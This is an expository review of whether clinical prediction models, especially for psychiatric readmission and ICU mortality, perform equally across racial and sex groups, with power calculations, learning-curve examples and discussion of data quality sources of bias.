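Researchers know little about whether these models work equally well for different groups. The 2019 study found a significant gap only by insurance type. No later study appears to report error rates by sex or race for models that predict 30-day psychiatric readmission. The models are weak predictors, and most of the data sets are so small that they could reveal only a very large gap. Evidence is better for related predictions, such as readmission to general hospitals, violence on psychiatric wards and suicide attempts.

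### Why readmission is hard to predict

Much of what brings patients back to a psychiatric ward, such as losing a home or stopping a drug, happens after discharge, so it can't be in the record when the model makes its prediction. Earlier events are often missing too. Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, note that hospitals record follow-up care, medication use and socioeconomic status inconsistently or incompletely. They tried adding each patient's insurance type and the income, poverty and education levels of their zip code, but only one model at one hospital improved notably. A zip code's average income is a poor guide to whether a particular patient has a home or a job.

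Clinicians also tend not to discharge patients they expect to relapse within days, so the model has to predict readmissions that staff mostly did not expect.

Researchers turned to clinical notes because the notes contain details that billing codes leave out. Rumshisky, Ghassemi and colleagues (2016) sorted the words of discharge summaries into topics, as Chen and colleagues later did, and found that the topics improved predictions for patients with major depression.

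A team at a Boston teaching hospital then applied this approach to all 5,076 admissions to a general psychiatric unit from 2009 to 2016. The team predicted whether patients would return to the hospital for any reason within 180 days, which happened in 23% of cases. A model with age, sex, race, insurance and a score for physical illness had an AUROC of 0.675. Adding the words and topics of the discharge summary and the number of recent psychiatric admissions raised it to 0.726. The team also tried LSTMs, but these did poorly because the summaries were too long.

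Three psychiatrists and four graduate students made the same prediction for 75 of the patients. The psychiatrists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 48% and the students 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models did better than the average human rater. The psychiatrists were at a disadvantage because they couldn't meet the patients and didn't have the number of earlier admissions. Still, the result suggests that the models didn't miss a clue that an experienced reader would find obvious.

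The team did not compare errors by race or sex, and its outcome measure would complicate a comparison of women and men. Words about pregnancy were among the strongest predictors. If the team counted admissions for childbirth, some of the women's "readmissions" were births, which are easy to predict and need not involve a relapse. A low false negative rate for women could then come partly from predicting births.

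Reported accuracy varies widely between studies and can drop sharply on new patients. *Individualized prediction of psychiatric readmissions for patients with major depressive disorder* reports an AUROC of 0.81 for readmission within 30 days and 0.71 within a year. In *Predicting high-cost care in a mental health setting*, a readmission model's AUROC fell from 0.84 on the patients used to develop it to 0.59 on a second sample, and the share of readmissions it identified fell from 67% to 47%. Since overall accuracy can fall this much, a gap between groups, or the lack of one, may not carry over to new patients either.

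### Four hospitals in one city

Ren and colleagues assembled the largest of these data sets, from four Boston hospitals in the same health system. They report a total of 52,237 stays by patients with mood or psychotic disorders, although the figures for each hospital add up to 51,076.

| | McLean | Massachusetts General | Brigham and Women's | Faulkner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 29,845 | 18,772 | 1,406 | 1,053 |
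| Women | 54.7% | 47.9% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Black patients | 5.1% | 8.3% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, for any reason | 28.3% | 43.3% | 32.9% | 21.1% |
| AUROC of logistic regression | 0.6 or lower | 0.678 | 0.6 or lower | 0.6 or lower |

The researchers trained a logistic regression and a random forest for each hospital, using age, sex, race, length of stay and four groups of diagnoses. They then tested each model at its own hospital and at the other three. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity as 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity). The score averaged 0.661 at a model's own hospital and 0.616 at the others.

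These F1 scores look too high for such low AUROCs. Flagging every patient at McLean would give a PPV of 28.3%, a sensitivity of 100% and an F1 score of 0.44, and a model with an AUROC of about 0.6 can't do much better. The published averages may therefore include scores for identifying patients who did not return. At Brigham and Women's, the random forest classified 65.6% of patients correctly, slightly less than the 67.1% achieved by predicting that nobody would return.

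The same patient characteristics also predicted readmission differently at different hospitals. Each extra day in the hospital was associated with about 1% higher odds of readmission at Brigham and Women's and at Faulkner, but about 2% lower odds at Massachusetts General. Ren and colleagues tried to correct for differences in the mix of patients by reweighting one hospital's training data to resemble the patients at a second hospital. If q is the estimated probability that a patient with a given profile comes from the second hospital, the patient gets a weight of q/(1 − q), so a patient with a q of 75% counts three times. The reweighting hardly helped, which suggests that the hospitals differ in more than the patient characteristics the researchers could measure.

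Such differences could produce a racial gap even if a model were equally accurate for Black and White patients within each hospital. The two small hospitals account for 15% of Black patients' stays but only 4% of White patients'. If the health system trained a single model on all four hospitals, 95% of the data would come from McLean and Massachusetts General. The model would probably fit the two small hospitals worst, which would affect a larger share of Black patients than of White patients.

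With the other variables held constant, Black patients' odds of readmission did not differ significantly from White patients' at any of the four hospitals. Men's odds were 40% higher than women's at Massachusetts General and 10% higher at McLean. If these odds reflect the actual readmission rates, men's higher base rate would tend to raise their error rate. In the 2019 study, however, women had the higher error rate, though the difference was not significant.

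*Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction* (Yoon, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used 23,978 discharge notes from the same hospitals. Such notes are usually far too long for BERT, so the language model Mistral 7B summarized each one in three ways: as a plain paragraph, as a timeline, and as a list of risk factors that psychiatric experts had chosen. The researchers trained BiomedBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, on all three kinds of summary and averaged its three predicted risks for each patient. The AUROC was 0.67 at Massachusetts General, 0.60 at McLean, 0.59 at Brigham and Women's and 0.54 at Faulkner. At Faulkner, a simple word-count model that used the full notes did better, at 0.58.

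When BiomedBERT used only one kind of summary, the risk-factor summaries gave the lowest AUROC at three of the four hospitals, even though they covered family, work and substance use, which should bear directly on whether a patient comes back. Either the notes contain little useful detail on these subjects or the summaries lost it. In *Analysis of risk factor domains in psychosis patient health records*, Holderness, Miller and colleagues (2019) had already trained neural networks to pick out sentences about such risk factors, as a first step toward predicting readmission.

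Yoon and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B to predict readmission directly, and it did no better than the trained models. Both language models are small by current standards. Much larger ones have since predicted ICU deaths well from notes, so the results from Boston may understate how well a newer model could predict readmission from psychiatric notes.

Neither study reports errors by race or sex, although Ren and colleagues had both fields in their data. *Relapse risk prediction in patients with first-episode bipolar disorder* comes closer to an audit because it assesses AUROC and calibration by sex, immigration status and education for a model of hospitalization within two years of a first episode. However, two years is much longer than 30 days, and immigration status is not a substitute for race.

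### How many readmissions would reveal a gap?

Suppose a model misses 50% of readmissions in one group and 55% in another. A study needs enough readmitted patients to have a good chance of detecting this difference. Researchers call that chance the study's power and usually aim for 80%. If the groups are equally large, the number of readmitted patients needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [FNR₁(1 − FNR₁) + FNR₂(1 − FNR₂)] ÷ (FNR₁ − FNR₂)².

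The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Here n is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

| FNR in the two groups | Readmitted patients needed per group | Test patients needed per group if 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 7,800 |
| 50% and 60% | 384 | 1,920 |
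| 50% and 70% | 90 | 450 |

A 20% test split of the 2019 psychiatric data contains about 843 notes. If 20% of those patients returned, there would be about 169 readmissions, or 84 for each sex. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in false-negative rate (FNR) between women and men if the gap were about 21 percentage points. If a tenth of the notes concerned Black patients, they would account for only 17 of the readmissions, and the gap between them and everyone else would have to be about 30 points to have the same chance of being detected.

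Some newer studies are still small. *Predicting One-Year Psychiatric Rehospitalization Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Methods* (Aydın, Karaca and colleagues, 2026) included only 622 patients. If 20% of them returned within a year and half of those were women, there would be about 62 readmissions for each sex. Even with every patient in the test set, that would be too few to reliably detect a 20-percentage-point gap in the false-negative rate (FNR).

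Ren and colleagues could probably use their existing Boston data to rule out a large accuracy gap by sex or between Black and White patients. They held back about a quarter of the stays for testing. If readmission rates at each hospital were the same for all groups, the four test sets together would contain over 2,000 readmissions for each sex, enough to detect a five-point gap. They would also contain about 316 readmissions of Black patients and 3,465 of White patients, enough to detect a gap of about eight points. The smallest detectable gaps are actually somewhat larger because some patients had several stays.

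*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* shows the risk of judging fairness from very few cases. It compares deep learning with older methods and reports that in some tests its models found no suicide attempts among Black patients, which it calls unfair treatment. But the test data included only one Black patient with an attempt for one of the two predicted outcomes, and 12 for the other. A model that finds 20% of attempts on average would miss all 12 about 7% of the time.

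### Readmission to general hospitals

Wang and colleagues (2024) tested three readmission models on 10.6 million discharges from general hospitals in two states. Two were simple point scores, LACE and HOSPITAL. The third was a more detailed model from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which they tested both as published and after retraining it on local data. In both states, every version missed a larger share of White patients' readmissions and raised more false alarms for Black patients.

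| Model and state | FNR, Black | FNR, White | FPR, Black | FPR, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 63% | 72% | 16% | 11% |
| LACE, Florida | 60% | 71% | 18% | 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 69% | 75% | 12% | 10% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 59% | 71% | 14% | 12% |
| CMS as published, Maryland | 24% | 34% | 54% | 43% |
| CMS as published, Florida | 28% | 47% | 47% | 34% |
| CMS retrained, Maryland | 26% | 31% | 35% | 31% |
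| CMS retrained, Florida | 28% | 41% | 38% | 30% |

Black patients were readmitted more often (12.8% versus 11.1% in Maryland and 17.1% versus 13.9% in Florida). If their scores were also higher, a fixed threshold would produce the pattern in the table. Retraining the CMS model on local data halved the gap in false negative rates in Maryland and cut it by about 30% in Florida.

Hospitals within each state differed widely. The gaps were smaller in hospitals with a larger share of Black patients, and for LACE and HOSPITAL they reversed in Florida hospitals where more than half the patients were Black. Wang and colleagues warn against taking equal error rates as a sign of good care. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, both Black and White patients had above-average readmission rates.

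It is uncertain whether psychiatric models would show the same pattern. Most patients in general hospitals have physical illnesses, and their earlier admissions and chronic conditions predict readmission fairly well. The pattern also depends on Black patients having higher scores. In the Boston psychiatric data, Black patients' odds of readmission were similar to White patients' after the researchers adjusted for diagnosis and other factors, so a psychiatric model might not score them higher.

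### Violence on psychiatric wards

Researchers have audited a model of aggression in psychiatric care more thoroughly than any readmission model. In *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care*, they trained a random forest on the records of 17,703 patients at a large psychiatric hospital to predict whether a patient would have an aggressive incident. The model had an AUROC of 0.81.

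| Group | Patients with an incident | FPR | Share of incidents predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.6% | 4.0% | 31% | 0.82 |
| Black | 7.1% | 6.9% | 28% | 0.78 |
| Middle Eastern | 6.7% | 8.0% | 38% | 0.74 |
| Asian | 2.9% | 3.2% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Women | 3.3% | 4.3% | 34% | 0.82 |
| Men | 5.0% | 5.4% | 32% | 0.81 |

In general hospitals, Black patients had more false alarms than White patients but fewer missed readmissions. Here, they also had more false alarms, but the model did not detect a larger share of their incidents. If the model had only given Black patients higher scores, both figures would have risen, so it seems to have been worse at telling which Black patients would become aggressive. Their lower AUROC fits this explanation. The figures for Middle Eastern patients are less certain because only 37 of them had an incident in the whole data set.

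False alarms also matter more when predicting violence than when predicting readmission. Staff may guard a patient more closely or physically restrain them if they wrongly expect violence, whereas a false readmission flag may lead to an unnecessary phone call.

The false positive rate was 9.4% for patients brought in by police and 3.3% for those who came by themselves. It was 8.3% for patients without stable housing and 3.2% for renters. A model can therefore treat racial groups differently through how patients arrive and their housing, even if race is not an input.

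Staff assessments can be unequal too. Psychiatric News (2024) describes a study by Dharma, Bondy and their colleagues (2024) of violence risk assessments for 7,424 patients over 12,650 stays at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto. The researchers found inequities in the assessments of patients from racial and ethnic minorities, and concluded that the main reasons were admission by police, housing and severe mental illness. Replacing a biased model with staff assessments would therefore not necessarily remove the bias.

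### Suicide attempts and sedatives

The evidence that models perform worse for women is stronger for suicide attempts than for readmission. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* uses records from the same Boston health system as the studies by Ren and Yoon. Its models predicted attempts over 18 months for 7,825 psychiatric inpatients, 13,098 psychiatric emergency patients and 1.2 million general outpatients. These models consistently performed better for men than for women.

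The results by race were mixed. AUROC was higher for White than for Hispanic outpatients, but in the psychiatric emergency department it was highest for Asian patients. The researchers analyzed race and sex together only for outpatients, by far the largest group. This analysis found differences between men and women of the same race, which an audit by race alone would have missed. The model performed better on all three measures (AUROC, sensitivity and PPV) for White men than for White or Hispanic women, and PPV was also higher for Black men than for Black women.

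A larger study of suicide prediction found a clearer gap by race. According to HealthITAnalytics, researchers used data from nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits in seven health systems to predict suicide deaths within 90 days. They built a logistic regression and a random forest, and predictions were more accurate for White patients, the largest group, than for smaller racial and ethnic groups. The size of this gap can't be assumed to apply to readmission, because the study covered outpatients and suicide is far rarer than readmission.

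*Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* (Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues, 2022) studied a treatment decision instead of an outcome. Its models used data from the first 14 days of 3,192 psychiatric admissions in Utrecht, the Netherlands, to predict whether the patient would later receive benzodiazepines, a class of addictive sedatives. The models favored men on all four fairness metrics. But two of the metrics test demographic parity, meaning whether a model predicts the drug equally often for both sexes, so even an accurate model would show a gap on them if doctors gave the drug to one sex more often.

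## Do gaps arise because minority patients are few in the training data?

Training adjusts a model to make its total error as small as possible, so the largest group of patients has the most influence on the result. In the ICU notes that Irene Chen and colleagues analyzed in 2018, 71% of patients were White and 3.2% were Hispanic. Suppose a change to the model lowers the error rate by one percentage point for White patients, raises it by 20 points for Hispanic patients and affects nobody else. The improvement for White patients lowers the total error rate by 0.71 points, and the added errors for Hispanic patients raise it by only 0.64, so training keeps the change.

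Researchers often attribute performance gaps to the small number of minority patients in the training data. Afrose and colleagues link the benchmark LSTM's missed deaths among Black patients to that group's small size. But the same network missed a much smaller share of deaths among Hispanic patients, who were even fewer, although both figures are based on few deaths. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* also suggests that uneven representation caused its gap between White patients (AUROC 0.901) and Black patients (0.870). Yet women were also a minority in its data, and their AUROC was slightly higher than men's (0.900 against 0.892).

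A model can be less accurate for a group that has few patients in the training data, but this explains only some of the measured gaps. It explains gaps between women and men particularly poorly.

### Noise, bias and variance

In 2018, Chen and colleagues showed how to separate the effect of scarcity from other causes. They split a group's expected error, meaning its average over all the training sets a hospital might have collected, into three parts:

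expected error = noise + bias + variance.

**Noise** is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the recorded data. Suppose 30% of patients with the same record die. The best yes-or-no prediction for these patients is survival, which is wrong 30% of the time. The record may lack what distinguishes the patients who die, such as how frail they were before admission.

Noise can differ between groups. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) give the example of chest X-rays, where breast tissue can obscure the lungs. They also note that older patients tend to have more illnesses at once, which can make their outcomes harder to predict.

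**Bias** has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the debate. It is the error from a gap between the best prediction and the typical one, which most models would make if trained on different samples of patients. A logistic regression, for example, might have a single weight for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. If high creatinine signals sudden kidney damage in most patients but a long-standing illness in one group, no single weight suits everyone. Training fits the weight mostly to the larger group, and collecting more patients in the same proportions does not help.

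**Variance** is the error that comes from training on one particular sample of patients. If a group has few records, a handful of unusual patients can change what the model learns about it. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) analyzes deaths among Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients in eICU, using 67 predictors. Each group had between 42 and 68 deaths, at most about one per predictor.

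The same problem affects any rare type of patient. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* examines a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three risk factors. With 453 patients in the training data, the 95% interval around a person's predicted risk is 8 percentage points wide on average, but it runs from 28% to 70% for people with an uncommon combination of risk factors and a true risk of 49%. Narrowing everyone's interval to 10 points or less would require 9,126 patients.

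For yes-or-no predictions, noise and variance need weights, because a model that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by luck. In the example with 30% mortality, suppose 80% of training sets produce a model that predicts survival and 20% produce one that predicts death. The typical prediction is also the best one, so bias is zero and variance is 20%. The weight on noise is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and the weight on variance is 1, so the expected error is 0.6 × 30% + 20% = 38%. Counting the mistakes directly also gives 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%.

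The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so its gap is the difference in noise. If noise is 10% in one group and 13% in another, no model can bring the second group's error below 13% using the same variables. The two error rates can be equal only if the first group's error is at least three points above its 10% minimum, or if researchers record a new variable that makes the second group's outcomes easier to predict.

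Petersen and colleagues call the first option "leveling down" and consider it especially undesirable in health care. They also point out that scarcity never affects noise, so it can widen a gap only through bias and variance.

### What more records would do

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues describe each group's curve with the formula

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

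where n is the number of records from the group. α sets how much extra error comes from having few records, and β sets how quickly that error shrinks. δ is the error that would remain with unlimited records. It consists of noise and any bias that more data cannot remove.

In the following invented example, α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10 for both groups, and the model learns about each group only from that group's records. The percentages in the text of the 2018 paper imply 18,322 White and 880 Hispanic patients, which differ slightly from the counts in its appendix.

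| Group | Records | Extra error from limited records | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,322 | 0.7% | 10.7% |
| Hispanic | 880 | 3.4% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic, records doubled | 1,760 | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| Hispanic, records quadrupled | 3,520 | 1.7% | 11.7% |

The whole 2.6-point gap comes from having too few records from Hispanic patients, and doubling those records removes about one point. With a β of 0.5, halving the extra error always takes four times as many records.

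Real models also learn about one group from the records of others. If everything the model learned from other patients applied equally to Hispanic patients, all 25,879 records would count for both groups, and both would have an error of 10.6%, with no gap. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group in preliminary tests, errors rose because each model had fewer records to learn from.

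Separate models can still help when groups differ enough. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* tested this on two data sets. In the larger one, training only on women raised accuracy for women from 85.5% to 90.7%. In the smaller one, training on either sex alone cut overall accuracy from 84% to about 75%. A separate model doesn't have to fit both sexes, which reduces statistical bias, but its smaller training set increases variance.

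Chen and colleagues also describe a gap outside medicine that scarcity does seem to explain. They predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, and only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The error was larger for women's books, but the fitted curves leveled off at almost the same value for both sexes. When they added reviews of women's books and kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

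### What happened in the ICU data

The researchers then trained their ICU mortality model on larger and larger parts of the MIMIC-III data, with 50 trials. Errors fell in all five ethnic groups and seemed to be leveling off. Some gaps between groups shrank as the training set grew, but others did not.

The small Hispanic group had the lowest error, and "Other", the second-largest group, had the highest. If the number of records decided accuracy, the highest error would have been for Asian patients, the smallest group, and the lowest for White patients, the largest.

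Chen and colleagues remark that the smaller groups tended toward the extremes. Chance can produce that pattern, because a rate based on few patients is more likely to be unusually high or low. The Hispanic result therefore doesn't show that models do better on small groups, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they do much worse on a group because it is small.

A newer model was not clearly less accurate for minority patients either. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports results for 5,000 eICU patients who were not in the model's training data. The AUROC was 0.875 for White patients, 0.913 for Black patients and 0.861 for Hispanic patients. The test data included only 28 deaths among Black patients and 10 among Hispanic patients, so these differences could be due to chance.

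Scarcity is a poor explanation for gaps between women and men because women make up about 44% of ICU stays in MIMIC-III. In the invented example, splitting the 25,879 patients in that proportion would give women an error only 0.1 percentage points higher than men's. The psychiatric data in the 2019 study had nearly equal numbers of women and men. The ICU model could still have been less accurate for women if their notes were less informative or if the model's form suited men better, but neither problem comes from a shortage of women.

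### Cancer patients

The 2018 model's error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups and did not follow group size. White patients had by far the most records, but their error rate was in the middle.

To see whether more records would help, Chen and colleagues varied the size of the training set and remeasured the errors for cancer patients. They estimated that adding patients would not reduce the error, and suspected that it came from the noise term of the decomposition. They recommended collecting more information about each patient, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history. A note may record that a patient has metastatic cancer but not how well the liver is working or which treatments have failed.

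Researchers could test part of this recommendation without collecting new data, because MIMIC-III already contains laboratory results for these patients. If adding those results to the notes narrowed the range of errors, missing information would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the cause could be differences in mortality between the groups of cancer patients, which the paper does not report.

### Experiments that change a group's share

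Researchers can test the effect of scarcity by changing a group's share of the training data while keeping the total size the same. In *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with an LSTM, the same type of network used in the ICU benchmark. The model predicted blood glucose an hour ahead for 101 White and 104 Black people with type 1 diabetes. For each participant, they trained 11 models on 100 other people, with the racial mix ranging from all Black to all White, and tested them on the participant's last week of readings. They then trained each model further on the participant's own earlier readings.

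The table gives the typical size of the prediction error (the root mean squared error) in mmol/L.

| White share of training data | White participants | Black participants | White, after personalizing | Black, after personalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 2.05 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 2.01 | 2.06 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

Replacing every Black participant in the training data with a White one widened the gap in glucose prediction error between the two groups by 0.04 mmol/L, which was statistically significant but small compared with a typical error of about 2 mmol/L. By comparison, errors were 0.48 mmol/L larger for children than for adults. After the models were personalized, the racial mix of the training data had no significant effect. However, glucose may change over an hour in much the same way in everyone, so a group's share of the training data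 could matter more for predicting death.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a group's share of the training data on accuracy for that group varied widely. They tested image and text models, including one that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For each attribute, such as sex or age, they trained on 11 mixes in which a group's share ran from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients at every share tested, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without any images from that source.

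A larger share of the training data had more effect when the network's internal representations of two groups were far apart. If a network represents older and younger patients' X-rays similarly, what it learns from one group also applies to the other. The researchers also checked whether a group gained more from a larger share if it had been rare in earlier training, if the model had predicted poorly for it, or if few of its members had the condition, but none of these was a reliable guide.

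All the models had trained on a random sample of the full data before the researchers changed the mix. Even a model with a 0% share had therefore seen some patients from the group, so the experiment may understate the harm of leaving a group out entirely.

The effects of sex imbalance are clearest when the training data are very unequal. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* reports that a brain-scan model's error rose slightly when one sex outnumbered the other by four to one, and rose more at ten to one. Among ICU stays in MIMIC-III, men outnumber women by only about 1.3 to one.

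Equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), the basic model did better for women only when it trained on women alone. Petersen and colleagues discuss a chest X-ray study in which predictions for each sex generally improved as its share of the training data grew. But for two conditions, including collapsed lung, the model predicted less well for women than for men even after training only on women. In Petersen and colleagues' own work on Alzheimer's disease, a larger share of women slightly improved predictions for both sexes.

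### Changing the share of ICU patients

In 2026, Irene Chen returned to the question with Erin Tan and Judy Hanwen Shen in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. They trained a logistic regression, a decision-tree model and an LSTM on 1,000 patients from each of 12 eICU hospitals. They then added either 1,000 patients from another hospital or only that hospital's patients from one racial group.

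Increasing a group's share or number of patients in the training data did not reliably improve the model's accuracy for that group. On average across the hospitals, accuracy for Black patients rose by 4.2 percentage points with the most helpful addition of patients from another hospital and fell by 4.1 points with the least helpful. Patients from another hospital can have different illnesses, treatments and death rates, so adding them can make the model less accurate for the patients it is meant to serve.

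The difference between how often the model predicted the outcome in a group and how often it occurred was a better guide to accuracy. Additions to the training data that narrowed this difference tended to improve accuracy, partly because the difference sets a minimum for the error rate. If 11% of a group's patients die but the model predicts death for only 5%, at least 6% of its predictions for that group must be wrong.

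These experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of scarcity. Each hospital's test set had 400 patients, and at one hospital only 5% of patients were Black, or about 20 people in the test set. The MIMIC-IV results are even less certain because the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients. When the team added emergency admissions to the training data of a model for urgent ones, the Black share of the data rose, but accuracy for Black patients fell by 4.2 points.

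Al Noman and colleagues trained an LSTM on MIMIC-IV in the usual way, then replaced its final layers and trained those on the same number of patients from each of 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The retrained model correctly predicted 75% of deaths among White patients and 81% among Black patients. It wrongly predicted death for 21% of White survivors and 28% of survivors in the "Other" group.

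The differences within groups were sometimes larger. The model correctly predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women with Medicare, but only two of five among Black women in the "Other" insurance category. The results for White patients are more reliable because the subgroups are larger. In four subgroups with 41 to 101 deaths each, the model predicted 68% to 78% of deaths. Most of the network had still been trained on unequal numbers of patients from each group, so the experiment shows only that balancing the final step of training is not enough.

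Comparable evidence from psychiatry is scarce. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* reports an AUROC of 0.713 for Hispanic patients and 0.726 for White patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reducing the number of White patients did not fully remove the difference.

### How much of the gaps does scarcity explain?

In the ICU data, the strongest evidence that scarcity causes gaps is the benchmark LSTM's poor ranking of Black patients' risks. The ranking seemed to get worse when Röösli and colleagues retrained the network on Stanford's few Black patients. High variance in a small group could explain that result, but so could chance, because the test set contained so few deaths.

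Many other gaps don't seem to come from learning too little about a small group. A model that has learned little about a group should rank its members poorly, which would lower the group's AUROC. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares patients within the same hospital across 117 chest X-ray models. No difference in AUROC by race was statistically significant, but the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 114 of the models. The gaps in false positive rate may come mainly from applying one threshold to groups whose scores are distributed differently. However, the AUROC test was not very sensitive, since a typical model's gap had to reach about 0.07 to be significant.

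Scarcity may matter more in psychiatric readmission, because the data sets are smaller and learning curves are steepest when records are few. If 420 of the 4,214 notes in the 2019 study were about Black patients, the invented learning curve would give an error of 14.9% for them and 11.6% for everyone else. The actual racial gap was not statistically significant, and the researchers published no learning curves by group for readmission.

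eICU is large enough for a better test for ICU deaths. It contains about 21,000 stays by Black patients, which would include roughly 1,700 deaths if the death rate was 8%. Researchers could set aside half of these stays for testing and vary the number of Black patients in the training data from none to about 10,000, while keeping the training data's total size and mix of hospitals the same. The test set would then include about 850 deaths, enough to measure the false negative rate for Black patients to within about 3.4 percentage points.

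## What else in the records differs between groups?

Adding minority patients to the training data helps most when their records are as complete and accurate as other patients' records. But groups can differ in how often staff test them, how well devices work on their skin, how nurses write about them, what a recorded outcome means, and which hospitals treat them. Adding more records of the same kind seldom fixes these problems and could make one of them worse.

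### Who gets tested

When a test result is missing, researchers often fill the gap with a normal value, so an untested sick patient looks healthy in the data. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of illness, the model will underestimate the risk of more patients in the less-tested group.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV and at a hospital in Michigan. They matched visits by patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). Before matching, staff in Boston ordered a complete blood count in 69.6% of White patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits. Matching shrank this gap to less than two percentage points, and Black patients had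 more tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage.

| Share of matched visits with the test, Boston | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The Michigan results were similar. Matching patients on triage scores could hide a bias if nurses underrate the urgency of Black patients' illnesses, but the gaps hardly changed when the researchers left the scores out of the matching.

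Findings from intensive care are also mixed. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* reports that Black and Hispanic patients in MIMIC-III had fewer vital-sign measurements than White patients in their first 24 hours, even after adjustment for health at admission. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, which covers 15,601 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, reports that Black patients had 19% higher odds of a first-day test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Women had about 6% fewer repeat tests than men. Both data sets come from the same hospital, so which group is measured more seems to depend on the test.

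More records could help a model learn what a missing test means in each group, for example that it usually indicates good health in one group but is a weaker sign of it in another. They still wouldn't include the results of tests that nobody ordered.

### Sedated patients recorded as comatose

A recorded value can also be misleading. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures consciousness from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15 (fully responsive). Staff can't score a heavily sedated patient properly and should say so in the record, but some enter a 3 and others a 15. In *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality*, van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2021) call such errors documentation bias.

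They compared an older ICU mortality model with a new one designed to withstand these errors, a generalized additive model, which fits a curve to each measurement instead of giving it a single weight. They grouped ICUs by how often staff entered a 3, and counted a predicted risk above 5% as a prediction of death.

| How often the ICU records a 3 | False positive rate, old model | False positive rate, new model | Deaths missed, old model | Deaths missed, new model |
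|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most often (top 5% of ICUs) | 35.6% | 17.8% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| In between | 27.7% | 16.7% | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Least often (bottom 5%) | 15.4% | 9.8% | 31.3% | 27.7% |

The new model halved the false positive rate in the ICUs that recorded a 3 most often. Both models missed far more deaths in the ICUs that rarely recorded a 3, a result the researchers don't discuss. Charting habits may not explain all of this. ICUs that record many 3s may also have more patients who really are in a coma, and more of those patients would score above the 5% threshold.

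This comparison is between ICUs rather than racial groups. Documentation bias would cause a racial gap if Black patients were concentrated in ICUs with unusual charting practices, or if staff charted them differently from other patients in the same ICU. The new model's results showed little sign of either. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.93 for every racial group and both sexes, and it missed 12.5% of deaths among Black patients and 15.0% among White patients.

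More records from the same ICUs would repeat the same errors. A separate field for sedation would help, because the model could then distinguish a sedated patient from a comatose one.

### Oxygen readings on darker skin

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each the blood absorbs. Skin pigment can distort the estimate. Researchers check it against a sample of arterial blood, which gives a more accurate value. According to *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022), oximeters overestimate blood oxygen by 1.7 percentage points on average, but by 2.6 points for Black patients and 2.5 for Asian patients.

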